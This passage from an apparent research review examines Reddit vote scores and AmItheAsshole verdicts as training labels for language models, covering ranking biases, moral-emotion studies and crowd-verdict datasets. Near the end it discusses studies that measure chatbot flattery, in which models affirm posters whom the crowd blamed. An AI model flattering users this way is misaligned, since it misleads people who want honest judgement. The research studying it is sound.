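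A better answer might not catch up either. In the second row, the later answer would start to close the gap only if more than 27% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 10% of its rival's readers. These figures are invented. Reddit's sort by estimated share of upvotes should soften the effect, since it doesn't rank a comment higher just because more people have read it.

The effects of early votes and position are hard to separate on a real site because the answers with the most votes are also at the top. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate them on Stack Exchange with instrumental variables. This method uses a variable that shifts, for example, an answer's position and affects its votes only through that shift. They concluded that ordinary regression had overstated the influence of the first votes by a factor of about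 two and understated the influence of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It had also understated the advantage of answerers with gold badges. The method depends on assumptions that researchers can argue for but can't check in the data.

### How much of the text's appeal survives

Scores are still far from random. Stoddard describes MusicLab, an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided visitors to a music site among several separate copies, or "worlds". Each world ranked the songs by its own downloads. A song could be a hit in one world and a failure in another, but the best songs and the worst songs each had about the same success in every world. If votes on answers work the same way, a large difference in appeal will usually show in the scores, while the order of two similar answers may be due to chance.

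Stoddard also estimated how many votes each article on Reddit and Hacker News would have received if the same number of people had seen each one with its score hidden. Actual popularity followed these estimates more closely than he had expected. This is good evidence that voters respond to something about what they vote on, but he measured quality by estimated votes, so an article that everyone liked for its indignation would rate as high quality.

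In a more direct test, an online game called GuessTheKarma, players chose between the two images in each of 400 pairs without seeing scores or rankings. Dev and colleagues found that Reddit scores didn't predict the players' choices very well. Scores might predict independent judgements of answers better, though, because images are a matter of taste.

### A score of 3 and a place at the top

Most Reddit posts in the false-vote experiments ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. A score of 3 is therefore above what is typical, but it reflects very few people's votes. If 80% of voters would upvote a good page and 50% would upvote a poor one, the chance that the first two voters both upvote is 64% for the good page and 25% for the poor one. If half of all pages were good, 72% of the pages that passed this test would be good. That makes the test useful for filtering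 millions of pages, but too unreliable for judging a single page.

Failing to reach 3 means even less, because perhaps nobody saw the post. Dev and colleagues cite a finding by Eric Gilbert that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time somebody submitted them. Reposting reduces this problem for a filter, since a page needs only one successful post to be included.

The top answer among several hundred has far more votes, so the whims of individual voters largely average out, but the effect of unequal attention does not. In the example of the two equal answers, a page with ten times as many readers would produce 800 votes against 240, making the earlier answer look more convincingly superior even though it is no better. DataComp-LM's classifier learned from the highest-scored answers on ELI5. A developer can be fairly confident that many readers liked those answers,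 but much less confident that they would have preferred them to answers far down the page.

### Bought votes and machine-written comments

The false-vote experiments also show what a manipulator could achieve. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* describes groups that agree to vote a post up or down, users who ask a few friends for early upvotes, and users who downvote competing posts. Sites can detect large campaigns and repeated votes from one internet address fairly easily, but the paper doesn't estimate how common the smaller tricks are. Two friends or two spare accounts are enough to raise a link's score from 1 to 3. Reaching the top of a large thread with false votes alone would take many more, but a few early ones might create a lead that other readers then increase.

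To confuse spammers, Reddit blurred the upvote and downvote totals it displayed. After July 2014 the displayed scores were also only roughly accurate, so a recorded 3 may have been a 2 or a 4.

Manipulators have more to gain from visibility now that automated systems draw on it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) is an audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that generates answers from users' comments. The tool disproportionately picked comments that were early, already visible and posted directly under the original post. The audit didn't test bought votes, but comments made visible that way would presumably benefit too.

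Machine-written comments are a separate problem, because the votes on them may be honest. If people upvote a chatbot's answer, the score still records their approval, but a developer who trains on the answer is copying another model rather than a person. If programs also cast the votes, the score doesn't measure readers' approval at all. In *VASTU* (2026), Goyal and colleagues warn that people could use models of a community's preferences to inflate the visibility of their content. For instance, somebody could generate a hundred comments and post the one with the highest predicted score.

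The same team removed likely bots from their data by checking usernames, which wouldn't catch a chatbot posting under an ordinary name. Their comments date from 2016 and 2017, when fluent machine-written comments were much harder to produce. Stanford used only posts made before 2023, so little of the text could have come from ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Older data is less likely to contain chatbot text, but its votes reflect the tastes of Reddit users at the time.

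### Comparisons within a thread

Goyal and colleagues ranked comments within a whole forum, which controls for forum size but not for the popularity of questions. Comparing only answers to the same post controls for both.

Correcting for time removes the older answer's head start. In the example of the two equal answers, Anthropic's Reddit rule would label the earlier one as better. Stanford's timing rule and Gao and colleagues' one-hour limit would both discard the pair. A minimum margin would not help, since ranking alone produced a lead of more than three to one.

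But none of these rules equalises attention once both answers are on the page, and none can correct for voters copying earlier votes. A later answer may win because a friend upvoted it in its first minutes and it rose to the top, yet under Stanford's rule, its win would count as especially good evidence.

Both problems have to be fixed before people vote. *Rating Effects* describes an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which showing posts in random order gave the least biased ratings, but also showed people many dull posts. A company that collects ratings on its own chatbot's answers can randomise their order and hide other people's ratings. A developer working from old Reddit scores can't do either, because the site has no record of how readers would have voted if the page had looked different.

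## Whether moral display earns more votes than careful reasoning

Scores are distorted when voters copy earlier votes or favour answers higher on the page, but neither habit by itself favours one kind of moral answer over another. Scores would favour moral display only if voters preferred it to careful judgement, as the applause view holds. There is good evidence that moral emotion spreads well on social media, but much less evidence that it earns more votes than careful reasoning. In the closest test so far, answers with more emotion and more appeals to values scored slightly higher and answers with more explicit reasoning scored slightly lower, but readable, quotable writing made more difference than either.

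### Reasoning, emotion and style in ranked answers

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and divided the ranks into four levels. Their detailed comparisons use 3,600 answers, one from each level for 900 questions.

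A language model scored every answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria, which the team put into three groups. "Logic" covers structure, evidence, depth of reasoning and engagement with other viewpoints. "Affect" covers the strength of emotion, appeals to values such as fairness or dignity, and whether the tone suits the stance. "Expression" covers readability, rhetorical devices and how quotable the answer is. The table shows the rank correlation between each group's scores and the level of votes. The first two rows divide the questions by subjectivity, and the last three divide the same questions by controversy.

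| Questions | Number | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 565 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Objective | 334 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| High controversy | 209 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Medium controversy | 473 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Low controversy | 217 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Averaged over the questions, the correlations are about −0.09 for logic, 0.07 for affect and 0.21 for expression. Under the formula given earlier for preference pairs, the higher-voted of two answers would have more explicit reasoning in about 47 pairs out of 100, more affect in 52 and more expression in 57. The correlation for affect is below 0.1, the lowest illustrative value used to work out how far selection by score could raise moral display.

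Moral disputes probably fall mostly among the controversial questions. If voters rewarded moral display, affect should matter most there, but its correlation is no higher than elsewhere. With only 836 answers to these questions, a correlation of up to about 0.07 in either direction could easily arise by chance, so the data can't establish that affect or logic matters for them. The correlation for expression is too large to be easily explained by chance.

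None of the three headings measures moral display or careful judgement specifically. Affect combines emotion with values, so a fond memory of a grandmother and a furious denunciation could receive similar marks. Under Logic, a one-sided case with plenty of evidence can earn high marks, and so can a fair weighing of both sides. The mark for engaging with other viewpoints comes closest to careful judgement, but Zhang and colleagues publish correlations only for the combined headings.

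Using a model to do the marking seems a smaller problem. On answers to 100 of the questions, its marks had rank correlations with the consensus of two human annotators of 0.93 for logic, 0.87 for affect and 0.94 for expression. The humans worked from the same instructions, though, so their agreement with the model shows that it applied the definitions consistently but doesn't show whether the definitions suit moral questions.

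Ranking within each question doesn't correct for posting order either. If well-reasoned answers tend to be posted late, that alone could produce a correlation as weak as −0.09. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that timing, exposure and the author's identity all affect votes, and they don't claim that any feature of the text causes the votes.

Another part of the study suggests that readers don't dislike explicit reasoning. In it, 100 university students compared pairs of answers, one from a real user and one from a language model, with the vote counts hidden and the order randomised. The model's answers contained more explicit reasoning than real ones typically do. In 60% of 134 pairs (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%), most of the students said they would rather like or endorse the model's answer. Model answers rewritten to explain less won 67% of 132 pairs, but the two confidence intervals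 overlap, so the rewriting may not have helped.

Students who must compare two answers probably read them more attentively than people scrolling through a page. But the model's answers may also have won because they were more complete or better written, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Language models are poor at predicting which answers win votes. When asked to write answers for different levels of popularity, four models added more reasoning for the higher levels. A statistical model trained on those answers ranked real ones no better than chance (a correlation of −0.07). When language models judged the real answers directly, the average correlations were between −0.13 and 0.18. These results are a further reason for caution about experiments that use a language model to predict votes, such as the test of forum names in COMPO.

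### Moral emotion and sharing

Researchers have studied what people share far more than what they upvote. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from a moral dictionary, words from an emotional dictionary, and "moral-emotional" words that appeared in both, such as "hate". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets on average. The increase compounds, so a tweet with three such words would be expected to receive about 1.73 (1.2³) times as many retweets as an otherwise similar tweet with none.

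Purely moral words had no clear effect on retweets for two of the topics and added only 4% for the third, climate change. A calm discussion of duties and fairness would therefore gain little, which fits the applause view. But the emotion that gained retweets wasn't always hostile. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, only the negative words went with more retweets.

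Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Twitter and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each moral-emotional word was associated with about 10% more shares, and each word naming political opponents, such as "Republicans" in a Democrat's post, with 67% more.

A sober report on the other party's tax plan would also name an opponent, so naming one isn't in itself moral display. Still, each word naming an opponent was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, so hostility was probably part of the appeal. Rathje and colleagues caution that their results are correlational and come from a very polarised period in American politics. They also cite a *New York Times* report that Facebook's internal research found more engagement with posts that users rated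 "bad for the world". If so, people's reactions to a post can differ from their considered judgement of it.

The effect of moral-emotional words did not appear consistently in other data. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the 2017 study's method to six more collections of tweets. Without control variables, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two collections, about Covid-19 and the Mueller investigation. They could apply that study's controls only to those two, and the effect then disappeared for Covid-19.

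The researchers also made up a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The number of those letters predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections. The letter count may predict retweets only because it is correlated with something else, perhaps tweet length, and the same might be true of the count of moral-emotional words.

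*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) successfully replicated the original study, using a method fixed in advance and 849,266 messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. Across 27 studies from five laboratories, the average increase was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%.

Committing to a method in advance addresses the worry that the researchers picked whichever analysis produced the effect, but not the objection behind the letter count, that something else about these messages may make people share them. Two members of the team had also worked on the original study, although the average across laboratories includes results from other researchers.

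*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) replaced the word lists with a language model. It reanalysed the three 2017 collections and Burton and colleagues' six, and found that moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine. For gun control, the expected number of retweets was 3.7 times as high.

This work is unfinished, and its large effects should be treated with caution. On a separate set of tweets, the model's labels for moral content matched human labels only 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the word lists did (68–70%). The comparison with earlier results also appears to mix two measures. The earlier figures for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 results for purely moral words, while those for Covid-19 and the Mueller investigation match Burton and colleagues' results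 for moral-emotional words.

These studies support a modest average effect on sharing that depends on the topic and can reverse. Li and colleagues found that Weibo posts with one more moral-emotional word per 100 characters got 34% more reposts when the topic was misconduct by front-line officials, 4% more when it was education policy, and 16% fewer when it was gender-based violence. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that tweets about Covid-19 research got 7.5% more retweets for each positive emotional word, with no clear effect for negative words.

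### Shares, likes and upvotes

When people share a post, their followers see it, usually under the sharer's name. Rathje and colleagues note that people therefore share partly to present themselves well, and that attacking the other party can make them look loyal to their own. Reddit upvotes are normally anonymous, so they do little for the voter's reputation. People also share posts to mock them. Reddit users can downvote a condemnation they find excessive, whereas Twitter has no button that lowers a post's retweet count.

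Share counts also magnify small preferences. Suppose each appearance of a tweet leads to 0.5 further shares on average. The original then collects 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1 share. If moral wording makes every reader 10% more likely to pass the tweet on, the average rises to 0.55 and the total to

0.55 / (1 − 0.55) = 1.22

The count has risen by 22%, although each reader is only 10% more willing to share. Ranking by score can also magnify small differences on Reddit, but it does so in a different way, so a percentage for retweets can't be converted into one for votes.

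Likes are similar to upvotes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, examined 397,897 YouTube videos that Korean and American news channels posted in 2024. They trained a model to recognise moral emotions in each video's title and thumbnail. In both countries, videos whose titles and thumbnails expressed condemnation of others got more views, likes and comments. Condemnation was the only moral emotion studied that was associated with more likes and comments.

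The effect was stronger for likes than for views, and strongest for comments. If condemnation had only drawn more viewers, likes should have risen roughly in line with views, so viewers were probably also more willing to like these videos. This supports the applause view better than the retweet studies do. But Park and colleagues did not test careful reasoning, because they classified titles and pictures, which have almost no room for an argument. People may also have liked a video for its reporting, whatever they thought of the title.

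### Sympathy for the injured party

Reddit posts about personal conflicts show a related pattern. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) trained a classifier on 1.26 million labelled comments from r/AmItheAsshole, where commenters must label who was in the wrong. The classifier correctly identified whether a comment sided with the poster 89% of the time. They then applied it to ten other forums for advice, confessions and conversation.

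The classifier processed only the highest-scored direct reply to each post from 2018. Posts tended to have higher scores when this reply was favourable to the poster. Botzer and colleagues read examples and found that many of the favourably judged posters described how somebody else had wronged them. The replies often expressed sympathy for the poster and outrage at the other person.

The team argues that the correlation shows causation, because people write posts before anyone votes and usually don't edit them afterward, so the scores can't have caused the text. But a third factor could affect both the verdict and the score. For example, a vivid story about a cruel landlord may get votes because it is dramatic and a favourable verdict because the landlord was cruel. The author's innocence may then not have earned any of the votes.

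The argument also doesn't account for the team taking the verdict from the top reply, which readers choose by voting. A high score attracts more readers to a post, and perhaps more sympathetic ones, who then vote on the replies. The post's score could therefore influence the verdict, although it can't influence the text. Having a fixed group of readers judge each post without seeing its score or replies would remove this problem, but not the effect of a dramatic story.

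Applying the classifier to other forums also adds some uncertainty. On r/CasualConversation, it counted many posts with no moral issue as favourable to the author. Botzer and colleagues report that the pattern also held within individual forums, so differences between forums can't fully explain it.

Even if the causal claim is right, it concerns votes on stories, not on answers. The outrage appeared in highly scored replies, but the team didn't compare these with calmer replies in the same threads, so outrage may be common among the top replies only because it is common among all replies to such stories. Condemnation and reasoning can also go closely together, as the r/AmItheAsshole comments show. "Because" was among the five words most typical of unfavourable verdicts, and the forum's rules require an explanation for every verdict.

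### Calm, sources and jokes

But some evidence links emotionally charged discussion to low scores. Soldaini and colleagues cite this finding, from Davis and Graham (2021), as one reason for Dolma's minimum score.

That link and the applause view can both be right, though. A condemnation that most of the forum agrees with may collect hundreds of upvotes, while one that attacks the forum's own views collects downvotes and starts a heated argument in the replies, whatever its own tone. A minimum score would remove the unpopular condemnation and keep the popular one, so the remaining text might contain fewer quarrels but just as much moral display.

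A forum's rules can also favour careful answers. r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers that the writer can support with sources, and its moderators remove many that fall short. Careful answers can score well there partly because moderators remove quick reactions before most people vote. A developer who counted votes without similar moderation would lose this benefit.

Humour also competes with careful reasoning for votes. The 2023 LIMA paper, on training a language model with a few carefully chosen examples, notes that witty comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones. This fits the finding that humour was valued on nearly every popular forum, and it may partly explain why expression had the strongest correlation with votes in Zhang and colleagues' results. A developer who removed every condemnation from the expenses thread would still train a reward model to score the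 joke above the careful answer.

### Signals that ask for more than approval

Some sites collect reactions that might separate judgement from applause better than a single score does. On r/changemyview, users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind, and they have to explain why. The award comes from someone who initially disagreed and evidently read the comment, so a condemnation that pleases only people who already agree would earn upvotes but no deltas.

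A developer could make a preference pair from two replies to the same post, one with a delta, which marks a changed mind, and one without. Anthropic's early preference data used the forum's votes instead, so a comment that persuaded nobody could count as better. But a delta doesn't always mean the reader is better informed, since a moving story or a false statistic can also persuade. Deltas are also much rarer than votes.

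LessWrong, a discussion forum, lets readers vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. A reader who shares A's view that padding expenses is theft, but thinks the comment adds nothing, can agree with it without raising its quality score. But readers who strongly agree may upvote both out of habit, which would make the two totals rise and fall together. A developer could check how closely the totals are correlated before relying on the quality score.

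Another method rewards approval from groups that usually disagree. The social network X uses a version of it to decide which user-written notes to display beside misleading posts. A simple version ranks each answer by its approval rate in the group that approves of it less. In an invented example, 100 managers and 100 junior staff read all three answers about the padded expenses.

| Answer | Upvotes from managers | Upvotes from junior staff | Total | Lower approval rate |
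|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, condemns | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| B, weighs both sides | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45% |
| C, jokes | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60% |

Ranking by total votes puts the condemnation above the careful answer, and ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates reverses that order. The joke ranks first under both rules because both groups enjoy it. Ranking by the lower rate can't remove moral display that pleases everybody, such as a fierce denunciation of someone who stole from a children's charity, and it may penalise a careful answer whose conclusion one group dislikes. A developer also needs individual votes to find the opposing groups, and Reddit doesn't publish them.

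Each of these signals changes the question that readers answer, which no correction to old scores can do. To find out whether the signals favour careful moral reasoning, researchers would have to compare the comments each one selects with those that ordinary scores select from the same threads.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies had people rate moral answers for both careful reasoning and moral display, without seeing the votes, and then compared those ratings with the vote scores. Having one group rate the reasoning and another rate the display would reduce the risk that a rater who dislikes an answer's tone also marks down its reasoning.

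For two answers to the same question, the researchers could then estimate

log odds that the first has the higher score = a × (difference in display) + b × (difference in care) + c × (difference in length)

with each difference in standard deviations. The applause view predicts that a is positive and larger than b. The community view predicts that a and b differ from forum to forum, so the researchers would need enough pairs from each forum to estimate them separately.

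The number of answer pairs a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If the answer with more moral display won 56% of the time, about 540 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split. If it won only 52% of the time, as the weak correlation with affect in Zhang and colleagues' data would imply, the study would need about 4,900 pairs. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their code, marking instructions and as much of the text as the sites allow, so other researchers could pick out the moral questions and add the missing ratings.

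## Crowd verdicts as labels of right and wrong

When a developer filters text by score, any moral preferences the voters have affect the selection as a side effect. Some researchers have instead used votes to label conduct as right or wrong. Much of this work relies on r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they behaved badly.

The resulting labels reflect the forum's opinion fairly well when nearly everyone agrees, but they are much less reliable when readers are divided, and those cases most need careful judgement.

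### How the forum reaches a verdict

Anyone who replies directly to a post is supposed to give a verdict as a short code and explain it. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) counted how often commenters used each code in a sample of posts.

| Code | Meaning | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | Someone else is in the wrong, not the poster | 54.4% |
| YTA | The poster is in the wrong | 29.8% |
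| NAH | Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| INFO | The commenter needs more information | 2.1% |

Other readers then vote on the replies, and the verdict in the highest-scored reply becomes the forum's official answer. According to Botzer and colleagues, readers upvote the judgements they most agree with and downvote those they disagree with. Votes here are therefore meant to show agreement, whereas Stack Overflow asks voters to reward useful answers.

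Even so, Botzer and colleagues caution that votes don't explicitly express a moral judgement. A reader may have upvoted a comment because it was funny rather than because they agreed with its verdict.

### From threads to datasets

Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. They counted only direct replies to each post, partly to make the verdicts more independent, and gave every reply equal weight regardless of its upvotes. The dataset keeps the count for each verdict code and uses the most common code as the post's label. These counts are often small, with a median of eight verdicts per post.

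*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the collection of moral questions on which Anthropic later tested its vote-trained preference models. About 11,000 of its scenarios are long posts from r/AmItheAsshole. For each post, the team added up the upvotes on all comments that found the poster in the wrong, did the same for comments that found the poster not in the wrong, and treated a negative total as zero. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them supported the same verdict.

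Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, labelled 97,000 posts with the forum's official verdicts and trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the post. Its accuracy was 62%, worse than the roughly 75% it would have achieved by always guessing that the poster was not in the wrong. Recognising a commenter's opinion from their explanation was evidently much easier than predicting the crowd's verdict. A second classifier, given comments with the verdict code removed, identified the verdict each comment supported 86% of the time.

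Sabri and Bsher (2023), in *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning*, trained two small language models, T5 and BART, to write an explanation as well as a verdict. They kept 270,709 of 817,661 posts, partly by removing any post whose official verdict differed from the verdicts in its top two comments, and trained the models to produce comments like the top ones. BART's comments matched the official verdict up to 85% of the time on data with equal numbers of each verdict.

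In a survey with 47 responses, readers ranked three comments on each of five posts. They put the human comment first 43.6% of the time, BART's 31.9% and T5's 24.3%. Readers did not rate whether the reasons were sound. A model trained on top comments learns whatever style of explanation got them to the top.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies, all from the second half of 2024. Like Lourie and colleagues, they kept individual judgements rather than a single winning verdict. They worried that language models might remember the original threads, so they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average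 of 32 per dilemma.

### A crowd split 55 to 45

Suppose someone writes that they reported a colleague for padding expense claims, without speaking to him first, and asks whether that was wrong. Of the 100 people who reply, 55 say it wasn't and 45 say it was. For simplicity, assume that each reply is equally likely to reach the top and that upvotes split in the same proportion as replies.

| Rule | What the thread becomes |
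|---|---|
| Verdict of the top comment (Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues) | "Not wrong" with a 55% chance, "wrong" with a 45% chance |
| Top two comments must agree (Sabri and Bsher) | Dropped about half the time, otherwise a single verdict |
| One count per reply (Lourie and colleagues) | "Not wrong" as the label, with the 55 to 45 count kept |
| At least 95% of upvotes (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No label |
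| Share of replies on each side (Russo and colleagues) | 55% "acceptable" |

The top-comment rule does the most damage, because it turns a divided crowd into one answer and leaves no trace of the division. If two identical threads went through it, they would get opposite labels with probability

2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495

Counting replies works better only if there are enough of them. Eight replies drawn from the same crowd would have a "not wrong" majority 48% of the time, a "wrong" majority 26% of the time, and a tie the other 26%.

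The 95% rule avoids such arbitrary labels by removing the hard cases. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test with clear answers, so they excluded ambiguous dilemmas throughout. They put about 1,000 posts with splits between 40% and 60% in a separate set without verdicts. The 55 to 45 thread could end up there, but a thread split 80 to 20 would be in neither set.

ETHICS scores only verdicts, and removing the hard cases makes it even less informative about moral display, because condemnation and careful judgement will probably lead to the same verdict on clear cases. Models trained on the clear cases were also poor at recognising contentious ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether three models were less certain about contentious posts than about clear ones, and the models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%.

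A side can also receive 95% of the votes with a much smaller share of the people who replied. In the expenses example, suppose instead that one "not wrong" comment reaches the top and collects 4,000 upvotes, the other 54 on its side share 400, and the 45 on the opposite side share 200. The "not wrong" side then has 4,400 of 4,600 votes, or 95.7%, and the post enters ETHICS as a clear case. Position on the page strongly affects votes, so some of the apparent consensus may come from the ranking.

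Nearly all these rules also discard the codes closest to careful judgement. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues, like Sabri and Bsher, merged "nobody is in the wrong" with "someone else is in the wrong", and "everybody is in the wrong" with "the poster is in the wrong". Russo and colleagues kept only NTA and YTA. They report that these two made up 98.6% of verdicts, but the shares they give for each, 63% and 27%, add up to 90%. Of these datasets, only *Scruples* keeps INFO, which commenters use when they want more facts before judging.

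Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues also removed comments scoring below 3, "for quality control". On a forum where people downvote comments they disagree with, that rule probably removes many minority verdicts, even well-argued ones.

### What a model can learn from the split

Keeping the split changes what a model learns. If the label is simply "not wrong" and p is the probability the model gives to that verdict, the usual training loss is −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. If both shares are in the label, the loss is

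−0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p)

and is lowest at p = 0.55. The first model learns to be certain about a case that divided the crowd, while the second learns the division.

Lourie and colleagues point out that a prediction of 0.55 is still ambiguous. It could mean that the crowd is almost certainly split, or that the crowd is probably near-unanimous but could go either way. They therefore have the model output two positive numbers, a and b, instead of one probability. The expected share for "not wrong" is a/(a + b), and a larger total means more confidence in that share. The pairs (55, 45) and (0.55, 0.45) both give an expected share of 55%. With the first pair, the actual share is probably within about five points of 55%, while with the second, a nearly unanimous crowd in either direction is more likely than an evenly split one.

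This method reduced the best model's loss on test posts modestly, from 1.046 to 1.030. The estimated loss for a predictor that knew the crowd's true shares was 0.742. Training on the plain shares, without the second refinement, did about as well on the posts used for development. The models did much better at a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two one-line actions that paid workers had compared. Lourie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have more trouble understanding complicated stories than making basic moral judgements.

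### Delphi and the difference between describing and advising

Delphi, the best-known attempt to teach a model everyday morality, took its verdicts mainly from paid annotators. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), it was trained on 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets, including the part of ETHICS about everyday moral intuitions. Crowdworkers had supplied the judgements in all four. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) traces the same training data to online forums such as Reddit. Both accounts can be true if the forums supplied the situations and the crowdworkers judged them.

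It is unclear whether the forum's votes decided any of Delphi's labels. That part of ETHICS contains about 10,000 short scenarios that paid workers wrote and checked, along with the 11,000 long ones labelled by votes. If the statement about crowdworkers is exact, Delphi used only the short ones.

Researchers who build such models can reply that they describe what people judge to be wrong without settling what is wrong. Lourie and colleagues take this position, saying that they work only on anticipating a community's norms, not on choosing which norms a system should have. They also warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and urge developers to consider whose norms apply before deploying a model.

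This defence is sound when a model is used only to predict what r/AmItheAsshole would say. Such a prediction is not a moral claim, just as an opinion poll is not an endorsement of the winning party. But some people who use the votes go beyond prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues say that earlier tests of common sense assess knowledge of what is, while ETHICS also concerns what should be. They suggest that models with such knowledge could eventually steer a chatbot's answers. A developer who did this would be using the crowd's verdict as a rule for the chatbot.

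Talat and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that even if the Delphi model fits its data well, nobody could reasonably expect it to do more than mimic the population that supplied the judgements. The name Delphi, taken from the Greek oracle, suggests that the model has learned a general sense of ethics.

The danger is that users will take the output as advice, whatever its makers call it. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague wants to know what to do, and "it's wrong" doesn't sound like a poll result. Russo and colleagues note that people increasingly turn to language models for moral advice. A website disclaimer is unlikely to change how users read the answer. A reply such as "about 55% of commenters would side with you" would be more honest and might help, but a model can give it only if its training data recorded how the commenters were divided.

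### Current models against the whole crowd

Russo and colleagues used their dataset to test ten language models. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the crowd's. The gap averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that mixed the models' answers did best, at 0.22. The models matched the crowd well when it was nearly unanimous. In the most evenly divided cases, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", in almost every run.

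Some of this pattern follows from the measure. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 0.05 when the crowd splits 95 to 5 and 0.45 when it splits 55 to 45, although it behaves identically in both cases. A model that flipped a coin would have the opposite pattern. The result shows that the models don't reproduce disagreement, which is a shortcoming for predicting how people would react, but it doesn't show that their moral reasoning gets worse in hard cases.

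The explanations differed too. Ten values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, while the top ten in the human comments made up only 35.2%. This suggests that a thread contains more of the relevant considerations than its top comment, the only one that counts toward the official verdict. It doesn't show that the average comment is more careful than the average model answer, because 32 people will naturally raise more considerations than one model asked 32 times.

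### The verdict as a yardstick for flattery

Researchers can also use forum verdicts to measure flattery by chatbots. If the crowd decides that a poster was in the wrong and a chatbot tells the poster otherwise, they can count the answer as flattering. This makes sense for posts that nearly everyone condemned. But if a "wrong" comment happened to reach the top of the 55 to 45 thread, a chatbot could be counted as flattering for agreeing with most of the people who replied.

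The result also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 posts from early 2025, changing either the wording of the story or the instructions. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as rerunning the same model on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view and without the forum's jargon changed 24.3%.

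Instructions mattered more. When the models had to choose a verdict first and then explain it, they blamed only the poster in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story and could answer freely, the figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers gave no verdict. The researchers had balanced the sample across one model's verdicts, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often models blame posters in general. Another model also had to infer the verdicts from the free answers, and two human annotators agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer blamed the poster at all.

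A model that hardly ever criticises people who simply ask for advice could therefore show little flattery on a test with forced verdicts. But an answer that doesn't assign blame isn't always flattery. In the original expenses thread, the careful answer, B, contained a question about the amount of money and a recommendation to have a private word, but no verdict on who was at fault.

Researchers can check a model's consistency without assuming that the crowd was right by telling the model the same conflict from each side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work on chatbot flattery in which Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the forum's cases. However, approving of both people is reasonable if neither did anything wrong.

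### Harsh on the absent party

The forum's users are fairly lenient towards the people who post. In Lourie and colleagues' sample, only about 35% of verdicts blamed the poster, alone or along with everyone else. The official verdict cleared the poster in 80% of the posts that Sabri and Bsher kept.

Commenters are much less lenient towards people who aren't there. The three codes that blame anybody make up 89% of all verdicts, and in most of those, commenters blame only someone whose side they never heard. Many posters may have been wronged, and people in the right may be more willing to post. Even so, a model trained on these verdicts would learn that someone is nearly always to blame for a conflict.

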